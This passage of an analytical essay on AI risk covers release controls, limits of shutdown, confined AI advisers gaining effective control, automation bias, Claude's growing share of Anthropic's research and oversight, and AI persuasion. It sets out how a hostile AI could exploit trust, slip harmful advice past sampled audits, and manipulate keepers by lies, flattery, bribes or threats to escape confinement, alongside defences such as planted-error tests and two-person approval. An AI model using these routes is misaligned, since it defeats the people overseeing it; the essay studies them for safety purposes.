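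Ten days before the intervention, an executive order had disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting", as quoted in NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. The government has still influenced releases since then. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. OpenAI agreed to let officials screen the model's users, according to *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* (Ruwitch and Simon, 2026).

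The administration reportedly completed a "voluntary framework" for such models in August but did not publish it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted in October that the public still did not know which models it covered.

These powers have little effect on models whose weights are already public. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) argues that the June restriction was difficult to sustain while comparable abilities remained available elsewhere. Raschka's dates support this over a longer period. No publicly available closed model matched Kimi K3.1 Pro's score for general ability until Fable 5.1 did in September, so K3.1 Pro must have scored higher than Fable 5. K3.1 Pro's weights became public on 4 November, less than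 five months after the government forced Fable 5 off the market. Anyone could then download a model that scored higher than Fable 5, though it was not necessarily as good at hacking.

A government could try to stop companies from publishing weights. In *The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) finds that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the US federal government only a narrow legal path to doing this. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) examines one unsettled question, whether weights count as speech under the US constitution. Even if an American law succeeded, Moonshot could still publish in China.

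### Can people simply switch it off?

A released AI is free to act until somebody stops it, and it may need only a short time to do harm. This applies even to a hosted model that the company can withdraw from every customer at once. Releasing such a model does not fit the definition of losing control well, because the developer can usually regain control with little effort.

The off switch protects people only if those who control it notice that something is wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic could each have stopped their models at any moment, but OpenAI took eleven days to realise what many of its agents were doing, and Anthropic did not find a January intrusion until August.

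They must also be willing to accept the consequences of withdrawing an AI. When Anthropic suspended Mythos 5 in June, the organisations using it to protect important software lost access too, and none of them got it back for two weeks. Anthropic had not wanted to withdraw either model, but the law required it. A company that suspected its own profitable AI, on weaker evidence and with no government order, would find it much easier to wait for proof.

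Even after a quick shutdown, somebody has to find and reverse whatever the model changed. If the weights are public, no single switch can shut down every copy.

The objection is strongest for an AI that misbehaves early and openly while one company hosts it, as in most known cases. It is weakest for an AI that has run an important operation well for years, because its owners would have no incident to cite as evidence, no staff ready to take over and a large bill if they acted on a suspicion that turned out to be wrong.

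## Control in practice by an AI that is still confined

A confined AI that officially only advises still has effective control, whatever its goals, if people always do what it recommends. Stronger confinement does not prevent this, because the advice leaves through a channel that the keepers built for it.

### How advice turns into decisions

A confined AI usually starts to gain control by giving good advice. Suppose a hospital group uses an AI to recommend how many nurses each ward needs. In the first month, managers check every recommendation against their own estimates. A year later, the AI has nearly always been right and the managers have other work, so they check less. Sotala notes that people may lack the time, opportunity, motivation, intelligence or confidence to verify an AI's advice. The hospital managers lose motivation first. If the AI then starts planning staffing for forty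 wards hour by hour, they lose the opportunity too, because nobody can redo that work by hand.

Following the AI's advice is now normal practice, and a manager who wants to depart from it has to explain why. Sotala draws on Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn, who wrote in 1992 about computers whose recommendations become so hard to challenge that the computer in effect makes the decisions.

Fear of blame strengthens the habit. Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that officials often follow procedures strictly so that nobody can blame them for mistakes. Sotala thinks obeying an AI would protect them even better. Suppose a manager is 90% sure a recommendation is wrong. If she overrules it, there is a 10% chance that she is mistaken and takes the blame, whereas her employers will blame the AI if she follows it and it turns out badly. A manager who cares mainly about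 her job will therefore follow advice she believes is bad.

Wallach and Allen described robots that try to locate hostile snipers and point them out to soldiers. Sotala comments that soldiers who trust such a robot could be seen as carrying out its orders, and that arming the robot would merely remove the formality of having a person pull the trigger. This overstates the robot's control when soldiers can see the target themselves and hold fire, but it is more accurate when they see only a mark on a screen. Human approval is a much stronger check when the person giving it has some source of information besides the AI.

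### A company steered by its adviser

In Sotala's scenario "Is humanity feeling lucky?", Google begins to follow a strategic adviser AI's recommendations on product launches and strategy, which makes the company more powerful. The AI then nudges Google into increasingly questionable actions that add to the company's power, and by this time society can't stop it. Hard-to-understand code written by the AI detects other organisations' AI projects and subtly sabotages them. Google ends up as the dominant world power.

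The sabotage goes beyond advice, because Google's staff are running code they don't understand, and that code affects other people's computers. This leaves a large gap in the AI's confinement. The scenario also requires a great many employees to go along with questionable actions and not tell a journalist. It is most convincing in its early stages, when the advice is good and following it is good management.

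### How readily people accept a machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount evidence against it. People may act on wrong advice, or they may overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested how often people act on wrong advice. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 university-educated members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or under. Each person saw ten pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most trials, an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, which was right or wrong at random, and the person could change their own answer.

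Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, and members of the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages appear to be shares of all trials, including those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the study's statistical model puts the rates at about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, according to the paper, which would make ignoring good advice much more common than accepting bad advice. This figure is probably too high. People counted as following advice only if they changed their answer, and the paper's total of 516 trials for cadets is close to the number of all the easier trials with AI advice (about 524). Many of the apparent refusals may therefore have come from people who were already right. In a clearer example from 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner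 that the ship's combat system had correctly identified as civilian.

The cadets' reasons for switching are more relevant to Sotala's route. They switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested (8.5% against 4.6%), and whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference. Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 review that found people make more errors of this kind with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varies. Both findings support the idea that people check an adviser less when it has a good record.

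The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, or when they already thought well of AI. The evidence on time pressure is weaker. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, notes that earlier research disagrees about whether time pressure makes the bias worse.

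Expertise may not protect people much from an AI's influence. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations shifted how much evidence people required before reaching a conclusion, and that experts were as susceptible as novices, although they were better at the task. But trust in a tool doesn't always grow. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study of judges in Kentucky, who adjusted their decisions to a risk-assessment tool and later drifted back towards their old habits.

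Judging aircraft in a survey is very different from running a company, because a wrong answer had no consequences for the participants and nobody would have blamed them for overruling the AI. The experiments are therefore good evidence that people defer to a machine with a good reputation, but weak evidence about how an official would treat an AI adviser they had followed for five years.

### Claude's share of the work at Anthropic

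The amount of work to be checked can grow quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's typical engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, but somebody still has to review the code. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading new code in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same speed.

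Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up. Claude now reviews proposed code changes before they go in. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on claude.ai.

Claude's advice on research is improving as well. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The result suggests that researchers have more and more reason to take Claude's advice, though it doesn't show that Claude has better judgment overall, because Anthropic chose moments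 when people had erred.

In September Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude now leads 26% of the company's AI research and development. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), that figure is for August, and in February it was below 1%. "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. Anthropic also relied on Claude to make the ratings behind these figures.

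Most of the oversight is automatic too. In August Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions, or over 20,000. Another system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of these, or roughly one in 2,000. The oversight therefore depends heavily on whether the software picks the right transcripts for them to review.

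Claude doesn't have effective control, because Anthropic's staff still choose the research questions, correct Claude and take over from it. They have corrected it and taken over less and less often over the past year.

### Maven and the school in Minab

The US military's Maven Smart System, which runs on software from Palantir, combines satellite, drone and radar data with intelligence reports to identify possible targets. According to research cited by Kahn and colleagues, twenty people using Maven before 2026 could match a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff during the invasion of Iraq.

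The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that Maven helped their forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. One strike on the first day hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, including 120 children. Press reports citing US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, explains that nobody had adequately updated the military's record of the site after it changed. By 26 November the Pentagon had not released the findings of its inquiry.

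People disagree about how much control human approval provided. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, while retired general David Petraeus said he believed a human made the final decision. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators have so little time to review the intelligence that meaningful human control is becoming difficult.

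Petraeus and Feldstein could both be right. An officer can make the final decision and still have no practical way to find out that a building is now a school.

The pace of the strikes doesn't show whether people checked the targets. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which would have left a single team no time to check anything, but twenty teams working at once would have had almost half an hour for each target. The attackers also chose when to begin, so planners could have reviewed the first day's targets well in advance. The case of Lavender, an Israeli targeting system used in Gaza, is another reason for caution. Kahn and colleagues think early reports were probably wrong to suggest that its operators had only seconds to decide, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence that commanders had chosen to accept.

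Better evidence would be a record of what the officer who approved the Minab target saw, how long the review took, and how often officers rejected Maven's recommendations. Maven has no known aims of its own, so the case is evidence only about the people who used it. But if officers approved the target mainly because Maven recommended it, they would also have approved a target recommended by a hostile system.

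### Losing influence with no AI intending it

People could also lose control without any AI trying to take it. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues called this gradual disempowerment in 2025. They warn, in a passage quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), that people could become "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes" if the systems that society runs on drift away from human interests. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly told the US Senate that people may lose control of AI by "gradually handing it over" as organisations turn to AI for faster and cheaper decisions.

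Suppose banks let AI systems decide who gets a loan, newspapers let them choose the stories, and ministries let them draft the rules. Even though each system does what its owner asked, after twenty years ordinary people might have little say in how their country works, and no single system would be responsible.

Effective control can develop through the same kind of drift as gradual disempowerment, but it gives one AI a position that it could use. If that AI turned out to be hostile, replacing it with a trustworthy one would remove the danger. Replacing one system would do little about gradual disempowerment, because every system involved might already be doing what its owner wants. The two can still combine, since an AI that had gradually acquired a great deal of power might later find a way to gain far more, as Sotala noted in 2016.

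### What a hostile AI could do with trust

An AI adviser in effective control of an organisation can direct its money, staff and legal authority, just as it could if the owners had put it in charge. A hostile adviser could also exploit people's existing trust in it. Its harmful recommendations would look like the thousands of good ones before them, especially if it deceived people about its reasons.

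A confined AI that advises people might need very few harmful recommendations to get what it wants. Suppose it makes 1,000 recommendations a year and auditors examine a random 5%. If one harmful recommendation is enough, the auditors have a 95% chance of missing it. If the AI needs twenty, the chance that they miss all twenty falls to about 36%. Auditors would do better by concentrating on the decisions with the highest stakes, provided they can identify those without the AI's help.

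But an adviser can act only through other people, so it can't make a company do something that the staff refuse to do, and it may lose its influence as soon as they suspect it. Effective control would therefore be most useful to a hostile AI for steps that look routine, because openly outrageous orders would put the staff's trust at risk.

### Keeping review real

Institutions already depend on experts whose work they can't fully check. Patients ask for second opinions, and shareholders rely on outside auditors. A defender of AI advisers can argue that audits, rival AI systems and a protected right to refuse the advice would similarly keep people in charge.

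Outside audits of AI companies have begun. METR examined Anthropic for 11 weeks and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

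An auditor who can publish a disagreement like that provides real oversight. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so other people cannot fully check METR's reasoning. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have.

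A rival system could check an adviser's work faster than people can. After Minab, US Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Such checks might catch an outdated record, unless both systems rely on it. Anthropic's Claude reviewer catches ordinary bugs, but it would offer little protection if the Claude instances that wrote and reviewed the code shared a hostile motive.

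The right to refuse the AI's advice does little good if refusing is riskier than approving. The hospital manager's employers would need to hold her as responsible for following bad advice as for rejecting good advice. It would also help if she wrote down her own estimate before seeing the AI's. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research showing that this reduces over-reliance, whereas explanations from the AI can increase it unless checking the answer is easy. But she would again be doing some of the work the hospital bought the AI to do.

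Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on preventing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, objects that when a strike causes grave civilian harm, no rule requires the Pentagon to pause, commission an independent audit and account publicly for what happened.

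People may sign every decision an AI recommends without really reviewing it. A low rate of refusals is hard to interpret, because if the AI is right 99% of the time, careful reviewers and people who approve everything will differ on only about one decision in a hundred. An organisation could test its reviewers better by planting 100 wrong recommendations in a training exercise. Catching 90 would show that they use their own judgment, while catching five would show that they mostly sign what they receive. The organisation could also publish how often its staff overruled the AI and what happened to their careers afterwards. It could switch the AI off for a week each year to see whether people can still do the work.

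## Social manipulation and how it differs from persuasion

A manager who follows an AI's staffing advice because it has nearly always been right is relying on a good record. If the AI instead earned the manager's trust by hiding its mistakes, it has manipulated the manager. The two cases differ in how the AI gained that trust, but they might look the same to an observer because the manager approves the recommendations either way.

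### Persuasion, manipulation and coercion

*Manipulation* (Todd, 2013) treats manipulation as one of many ways to influence behaviour, distinct from rational persuasion and coercion. *Online Influence Campaigns* (Musulan, Xia et al., 2025) defines the terms briefly, drawing on earlier work by Daniel Susser and others. To persuade someone is to offer reasons or information that lead them to a view or an action. To coerce someone is to narrow their choices with a threat. Manipulation changes how a person decides, often without their noticing, and frequently involves deception, which means leading someone to hold false beliefs. The philosopher Joseph Raz said that manipulation, unlike coercion, leaves a person's options alone but "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

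Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes several proposals and finds counterexamples to each. Susser and his co-authors define manipulation as hidden influence, but a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone hides nothing. Other philosophers define it as trickery that gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason, but peer pressure need not involve any of these. A third group defines it as pressure short of coercion, which covers nagging but not a well-told lie.

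In 1978 Joel Rudinow combined two of these ideas, proposing that people manipulate others either by deceiving them or by playing on a supposed weakness. Shlomo Cohen argued in 2025 that no strict definition will work, because influence shades from clear manipulation into clear non-manipulation.

In discussions of AI risk, social manipulation means getting people to serve one's ends by deceiving them, pressuring them or exploiting their weaknesses. This is close to Rudinow's definition but includes outright threats, because an AI released under blackmail is just as free as one released because of a lie. Social engineering is social manipulation aimed at gaining access, approval or secrets. The most common example is phishing, in which a message that seems to come from a legitimate organisation leads someone to give away a password.

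### Five ways to influence one keeper

Suppose an engineer has the authority to release a confined AI, and the AI wants her to do it.

An AI might show someone a true argument chosen for its effect, such as the twelve most favourable of a hundred facts about its safety record. Musulan and colleagues point out that factual information can be manipulative, depending on how it is presented. But every argument leaves things out, and fitting an argument to the listener isn't wrong in itself. A surgeon may reasonably tell a pianist more about the risk to their hands than another patient would want to know. A practical test is whether the AI left out something that it knew would change the person's mind. Omitting a failed safety test would be deception, but omitting 88 facts that merely repeat the first twelve would still be persuasion.

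The AI might flatter her. Deserved praise gives her accurate information about her work, whereas praise meant to make her less careful exploits a weakness, even if every word is true. A harder case is an AI that flatters everybody because its training rewarded replies that people liked, and that may have no plan for her. Michael Klenk's 2022 account of manipulation would still cover this case, because he thinks manipulators simply disregard whether their method shows people real reasons. His account is useful for AI systems because nobody has to prove that the AI had a plan. But such habitual flattery would not be hostile action, which has to be deliberate.

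An AI might plead with an engineer to release it, saying that it does not want to be confined. An appeal to feeling is not automatically manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the Golden Rule, which invites people to imagine being on the receiving end of an action. If the plea is sincere and the engineer grants it, she has released the AI voluntarily for moral reasons. If the AI only pretended to want freedom, it has escaped by social manipulation. The AI could use the same words in both cases, and there is no agreed test that could show which had happened.

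The AI might threaten to reveal an employee's secret. This is coercion if exposure would ruin her, and giving in might then be rational. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver set the boundary of coercion at incentives so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to resist them. A threat to tell her boss that she leaves early on Fridays is much weaker than that, so it is only pressure. Both threats count as social manipulation in the broad sense.

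Or the AI might offer a bribe, such as a cure for her daughter's illness. If it can provide the cure and intends to, it has given her a real reason and an extra option. The philosopher Joel Feinberg listed such enticement separately from manipulation, towards the mild end of a scale of force. If there is no cure, the offer is a deception. If the AI approached her instead of a colleague because her daughter was ill, it exploited a weakness, even if it keeps its promise.

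These distinctions matter for assigning blame and classifying what happened, but they matter less for security. An honest bribe can free a dangerous AI just as a lie can, so keepers who have learned only to detect lies would still be vulnerable. Keepers also cannot refuse all influence, because if an AI is safe, sound evidence from the AI may be part of how they find that out.

### One skill behind several routes

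Bostrom included social manipulation in a list of six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, a set of notes for an online reading group on his 2014 book, gives the others as improving its own intelligence, strategy, hacking, technology research and making money. Social manipulation would help an AI escape human control, win support and encourage people to act as it wished. It can therefore contribute to an AI's freedom and power in three ways:

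- **Opening the confinement.** The AI works on the few people who can let it out or widen its access.
- **Creating a wish to release it.** The AI works on its owners or the public, so that nobody has to break a rule.
- **Gaining power once free.** The AI gets people to provide money, computers, physical work or political support.

Most of the reasons for voluntary release depend on what somebody believes or feels. A board has to expect a profit, for example, or a designer has to feel that confinement is cruel. An AI could try to produce any of these beliefs and feelings, and it could also exploit the trust that gives a confined adviser effective control. Sotala's map of the routes to freedom lists social manipulation only under escape, which understates its role in the other routes.

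This changes how the probabilities combine. Suppose an AI has a 10% chance of success by each of three routes: tricking a keeper, winning over its owners and steering an organisation as its adviser. If the chances are independent, the AI has a 27% chance of succeeding by at least one route and a 0.1% chance of succeeding by all three. Now suppose instead that all three routes work if the AI is a good enough manipulator and none works if it isn't, and that there is a 10% chance that it is. The chance of at least one success falls to 10%, but the chance that all three work rises to 10%.

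Treating these routes as independent would therefore overestimate the chance that an AI gets free at all and greatly underestimate the chance that several defences fail together. Sotala is still right that any one route could be enough, but making people harder to manipulate would reduce the risk on several routes at once.

### How good at it an AI would have to be

Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. An AI need not start with all six superpowers, because strong research skills might let it build the social skills it lacked.

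The computer scientist Ernest Davis objected that a large gain in intelligence need not bring a large gain in power. Bostrom had suggested that a supercomputer would be to a person as a person is to a mouse, and Davis asked whether it might be more like an elephant to a mouse. The objection seems especially relevant to persuasion, which also depends on the listener. A brilliant person can fail to change a stubborn relative's mind, and being ten times more brilliant might not help.

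An AI could be dangerous without meeting Bostrom's standard, because one of Sotala's crucial capabilities can be enough. An AI that was skilled at manipulation but mediocre at science or engineering could gain access to existing power by influencing the few people who control nuclear arsenals and large companies.

How much skill this would take depends on the targets. Sotala similarly argues that the ability needed to cause a catastrophe with biological weapons depends on the world's defences. Powerful people usually have official procedures to follow, and advisers and rivals who would question a strange decision. An AI might therefore find it easier to influence a president on matters that look routine than to talk one into starting a war.

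### The AI-box experiments

The best-known attempt to test whether an AI could persuade someone to release it used people in both roles. Yudkowsky had been arguing with people who thought an AI that could communicate only by text would be safe, because they could always refuse to release it. In 2002 he offered to play the AI, with the other person as the "gatekeeper". *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) announced the first two games to a mailing list and proposed rules for later ones.

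Under Yudkowsky's rules, the players exchange text messages for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the release doesn't count. The AI player may lie but may not offer or threaten anything outside the game. The gatekeeper needs no reason to refuse but has to keep talking, and may not consult friends or a committee. If the gatekeeper tests something the AI has said, the AI player decides what the test shows. Afterwards, neither player may reveal anything except the result unless both agree.

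The rules are deliberately not designed to be fair. Yudkowsky wanted to test the claim that no words could ever change the gatekeeper's mind, and a single success was enough to disprove it.

Other people later played the game. The AI Alignment Forum's *AI Boxing (Containment)* lists 26 games by Justin Corwin. Tuxedage, who also played as the AI, won once and then played two more games to find out whether the win was luck. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a software engineer who writes as Datawitch describes losing to a housemate called Ra.

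| AI player | Games | Stakes or conditions | Result for the AI player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Two, in March and July 2002 | $10 and $20, which the gatekeeper would receive for holding out | Won both |
| Yudkowsky | Three later games | Far more money, after people had offered thousands of dollars | Won one, then lost two |
| Corwin | 26 | No time limit; Corwin approached the gatekeepers | Won many but not all |
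| Tuxedage | Two, after the earlier win | In one of them, $300 to play and $750 for a win | Lost both |
| Ra | One | No money; about four hours | Won |

If the reports are honest, they show that even a determined person can give in. Datawitch, who gave in, had been certain of winning. The people playing the AI had only human abilities and a few hours.

The games support little beyond that, and Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He kept the conversations secret so that sceptics could not read one and decide that they would have held out. But this also prevents anyone from checking whether the winning arguments would work for a real AI. A commenter on Datawitch's post pointed out that a gatekeeper might have given in for some other reason, such as wanting people to take AI risk seriously. Another suggested letting a trusted third party read the conversation and answer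 a few questions about it. Datawitch defended the secrecy by saying that the conversation contained private things and would have gone differently if the players had not expected privacy.

The gatekeepers were also an unusual group. Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who wanted to confine advanced AI and said they couldn't imagine being persuaded to release it. Tuxedage chose the highest bidders. Neither method selects for experience in guarding anything. Gatekeepers who win easily may see no reason to report it, and two people said in the comments on Datawitch's post that they had won. Even if Yudkowsky's five opponents had been a random sample, his three wins in five games would be consistent with a true success rate from about 15% to 95%.

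Yudkowsky's two losses and at least one of Tuxedage's came in games with substantial stakes, which might mean that people resist better when they have something to lose. There are too few games to be sure, and Yudkowsky also won one with high stakes. A real keeper would have more to fear than any player did, but might also have more to gain if the AI really could cure diseases. One gatekeeper who released Yudkowsky's AI still supported confinement afterwards, and saw the game as slight evidence of its limits but not as proof that it was useless.

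### Is there a ceiling on persuasion?

Yudkowsky's strongest claim was that an AI far more intelligent than humans could take over a person's mind through a text-only terminal. But if listeners can be persuaded only so far, greater intelligence eventually stops helping.

The history of supposedly irresistible influence suggests that there is a limit to how far people can be manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the popular picture of hypnosis and subliminal advertising as almost certainly a wild exaggeration. It also cites Michael Phillips, who argued in 1997, from a large body of evidence, that critics of advertising vastly overestimate its power. Advertisers usually want people to do something small, such as try another brand of soap. People are presumably harder to influence on matters they care about, and outside the AI-box game they can stop the conversation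 and ask a colleague.

A commenter on Datawitch's post made a similar argument from prisons, where inmates talk to guards every day but almost never talk their way out. Somebody replied with examples of escapes, but in the hospital cases the prisoners slipped away from their escorts rather than persuading them. The comparison is fair for an AI of roughly human ability but weaker for a far more capable one, because prisoners are on average no cleverer than their guards.

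All this evidence comes from human persuaders, so it can't show how persuasive a superintelligence could be. Controlled experiments with current AI systems are better evidence than role-playing games, but they can't show this either.

An AI might also achieve a great deal without being more persuasive in any single conversation than the best human. It could study each person and adapt its approach. Musulan and colleagues report that susceptible social media users are now relatively easy to identify from their online behaviour, and that AI has made convincing text much cheaper to produce. An AI also doesn't get tired, whereas Datawitch was exhausted after four hours and imagined facing a superintelligence for an eight-hour shift every day.

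There is probably a limit to how far anyone can persuade a forewarned person on something that matters deeply to them. But the help an AI needs may not seem important to the person who can give it. An employee who would never agree to free an AI might approve a routine request without much thought. Any limit would also apply to each person separately, and an AI might be able to try many people.

### Trying many people

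Suppose an AI has a 1% chance of manipulating any one person into giving it what it needs. If it tries 300 people and the chances are independent, the probability that all of them refuse is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The AI therefore has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

Those chances are unlikely to be independent. Employees of the same company have had the same training and warnings, and the AI may use the same approach on all of them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the approach works at all, and that if it does, it succeeds with one person in ten. Each person still has a 1% chance of giving in, but the chance of at least one success among 300 falls from 95% to about 10%. The AI would do better than this if it varied its approach, and worse if its targets warned each other.

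The AI would also find it harder to keep its efforts secret. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the attempt, the chance that at least one of the 300 reports it is 95%. As with failed escape attempts, detection can stop the AI before it succeeds. Its chance of success falls to about 9% if it approaches people one at a time, one in ten of those who refuse reports it, and its keepers shut it down after the first report.

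Those figures assume that the keepers act on a report, which OpenAI's staff failed to do effectively in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack. They also assume that people can recognise an attempt, but an AI that already talks to millions of customers could hide a few manipulative conversations among ordinary ones. Secrecy matters less to an AI that has already escaped, because a report doesn't reveal where it is running. According to Musulan and colleagues, Microsoft routinely faces millions of phishing and other attacks, so people who send phishing messages evidently manage without secrecy too.

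Requiring two people to approve any release would help more than making one person slightly harder to persuade. If each has an independent 1% chance of giving in, the chance that both do is one in 10,000. An AI that tried 300 separate pairs would have about a 3% chance of persuading at least one. In practice the protection would be weaker, because the first person to give in might help the AI persuade the second. Yudkowsky suggested testing a committee of gatekeepers in future games.

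## Evidence that AI systems can manipulate people

In the AI-box games, people played the AI. Researchers have since measured how persuasive real AI systems are by having them talk to thousands of people and recording how much those people changed their minds. They have also tested what AI systems will try, by staging situations in which a threat or a lie would help an AI reach its goal and recording how often it used one. An incident in July 2026 provided some evidence on both questions, because an AI agent put pressure on a real person who had no part in the test it was taking.

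### Debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of human persuaders in four experiments, covering 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Nobody told them whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, so the researchers could subtract any change in ratings that would have happened anyway.

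The AI systems, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, moved opinion by about 13 points. No group of people matched that.

| Human persuaders | How many | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
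| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. To give them a good chance of winning, the researchers let them choose the topics, paid them for about eight hours of research and offered a top prize of £1,000. Later, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Their results improved by about one point, which could easily have been chance.

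The AI systems seem to have won largely by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, whereas a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. This gives some experimental support to Armstrong's idea of limiting how much a confined AI can say, although the restricted AI still did as well as a coached debate champion. The participants were also bad at noticing false claims, so a keeper may not notice when an AI is making things up.

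The fourth experiment measured donations. After the conversation, each of 2,888 people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity. They raised 6.6 pence more per person than a conversation about something else did. Claude Opus 4.6 raised 21.3 pence more than that same baseline, over three times the canvassers' increase.

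Other research finds that AI is good at changing political opinions. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements and that Claude models were the most persuasive.

Most of the change in opinion had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. People who had talked to the AI about the charity were no longer noticeably more generous when they received a new bonus. Fading would matter much less to an AI that needed a single decision than to one that needed lasting public support, because a donor does not get the money back and a keeper who opens a connection may not have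 time to close it.

These results are most relevant to how an AI might gain power once free, since they show that AI can get money and political agreement from strangers. They also make it more plausible that an AI could persuade people to release it. But in each experiment the researchers paid people to have the conversation, and outside an experiment an AI would first have to get someone to listen.

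### Eight weeks of hidden argument

Much of the fear about AI persuasion is that a company, or an AI acting for itself, might bias millions of everyday conversations without users noticing. In May 2025, in a clumsy version of this, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about South African politics into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once, so the incident doesn't show what a subtler attempt could achieve.

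*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 registered voters from three US states. They used a chatbot built for the study, which ran on commercial models. After the participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, the researchers randomly divided them into three groups for another eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everybody) whenever the subject could come up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them finished with a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

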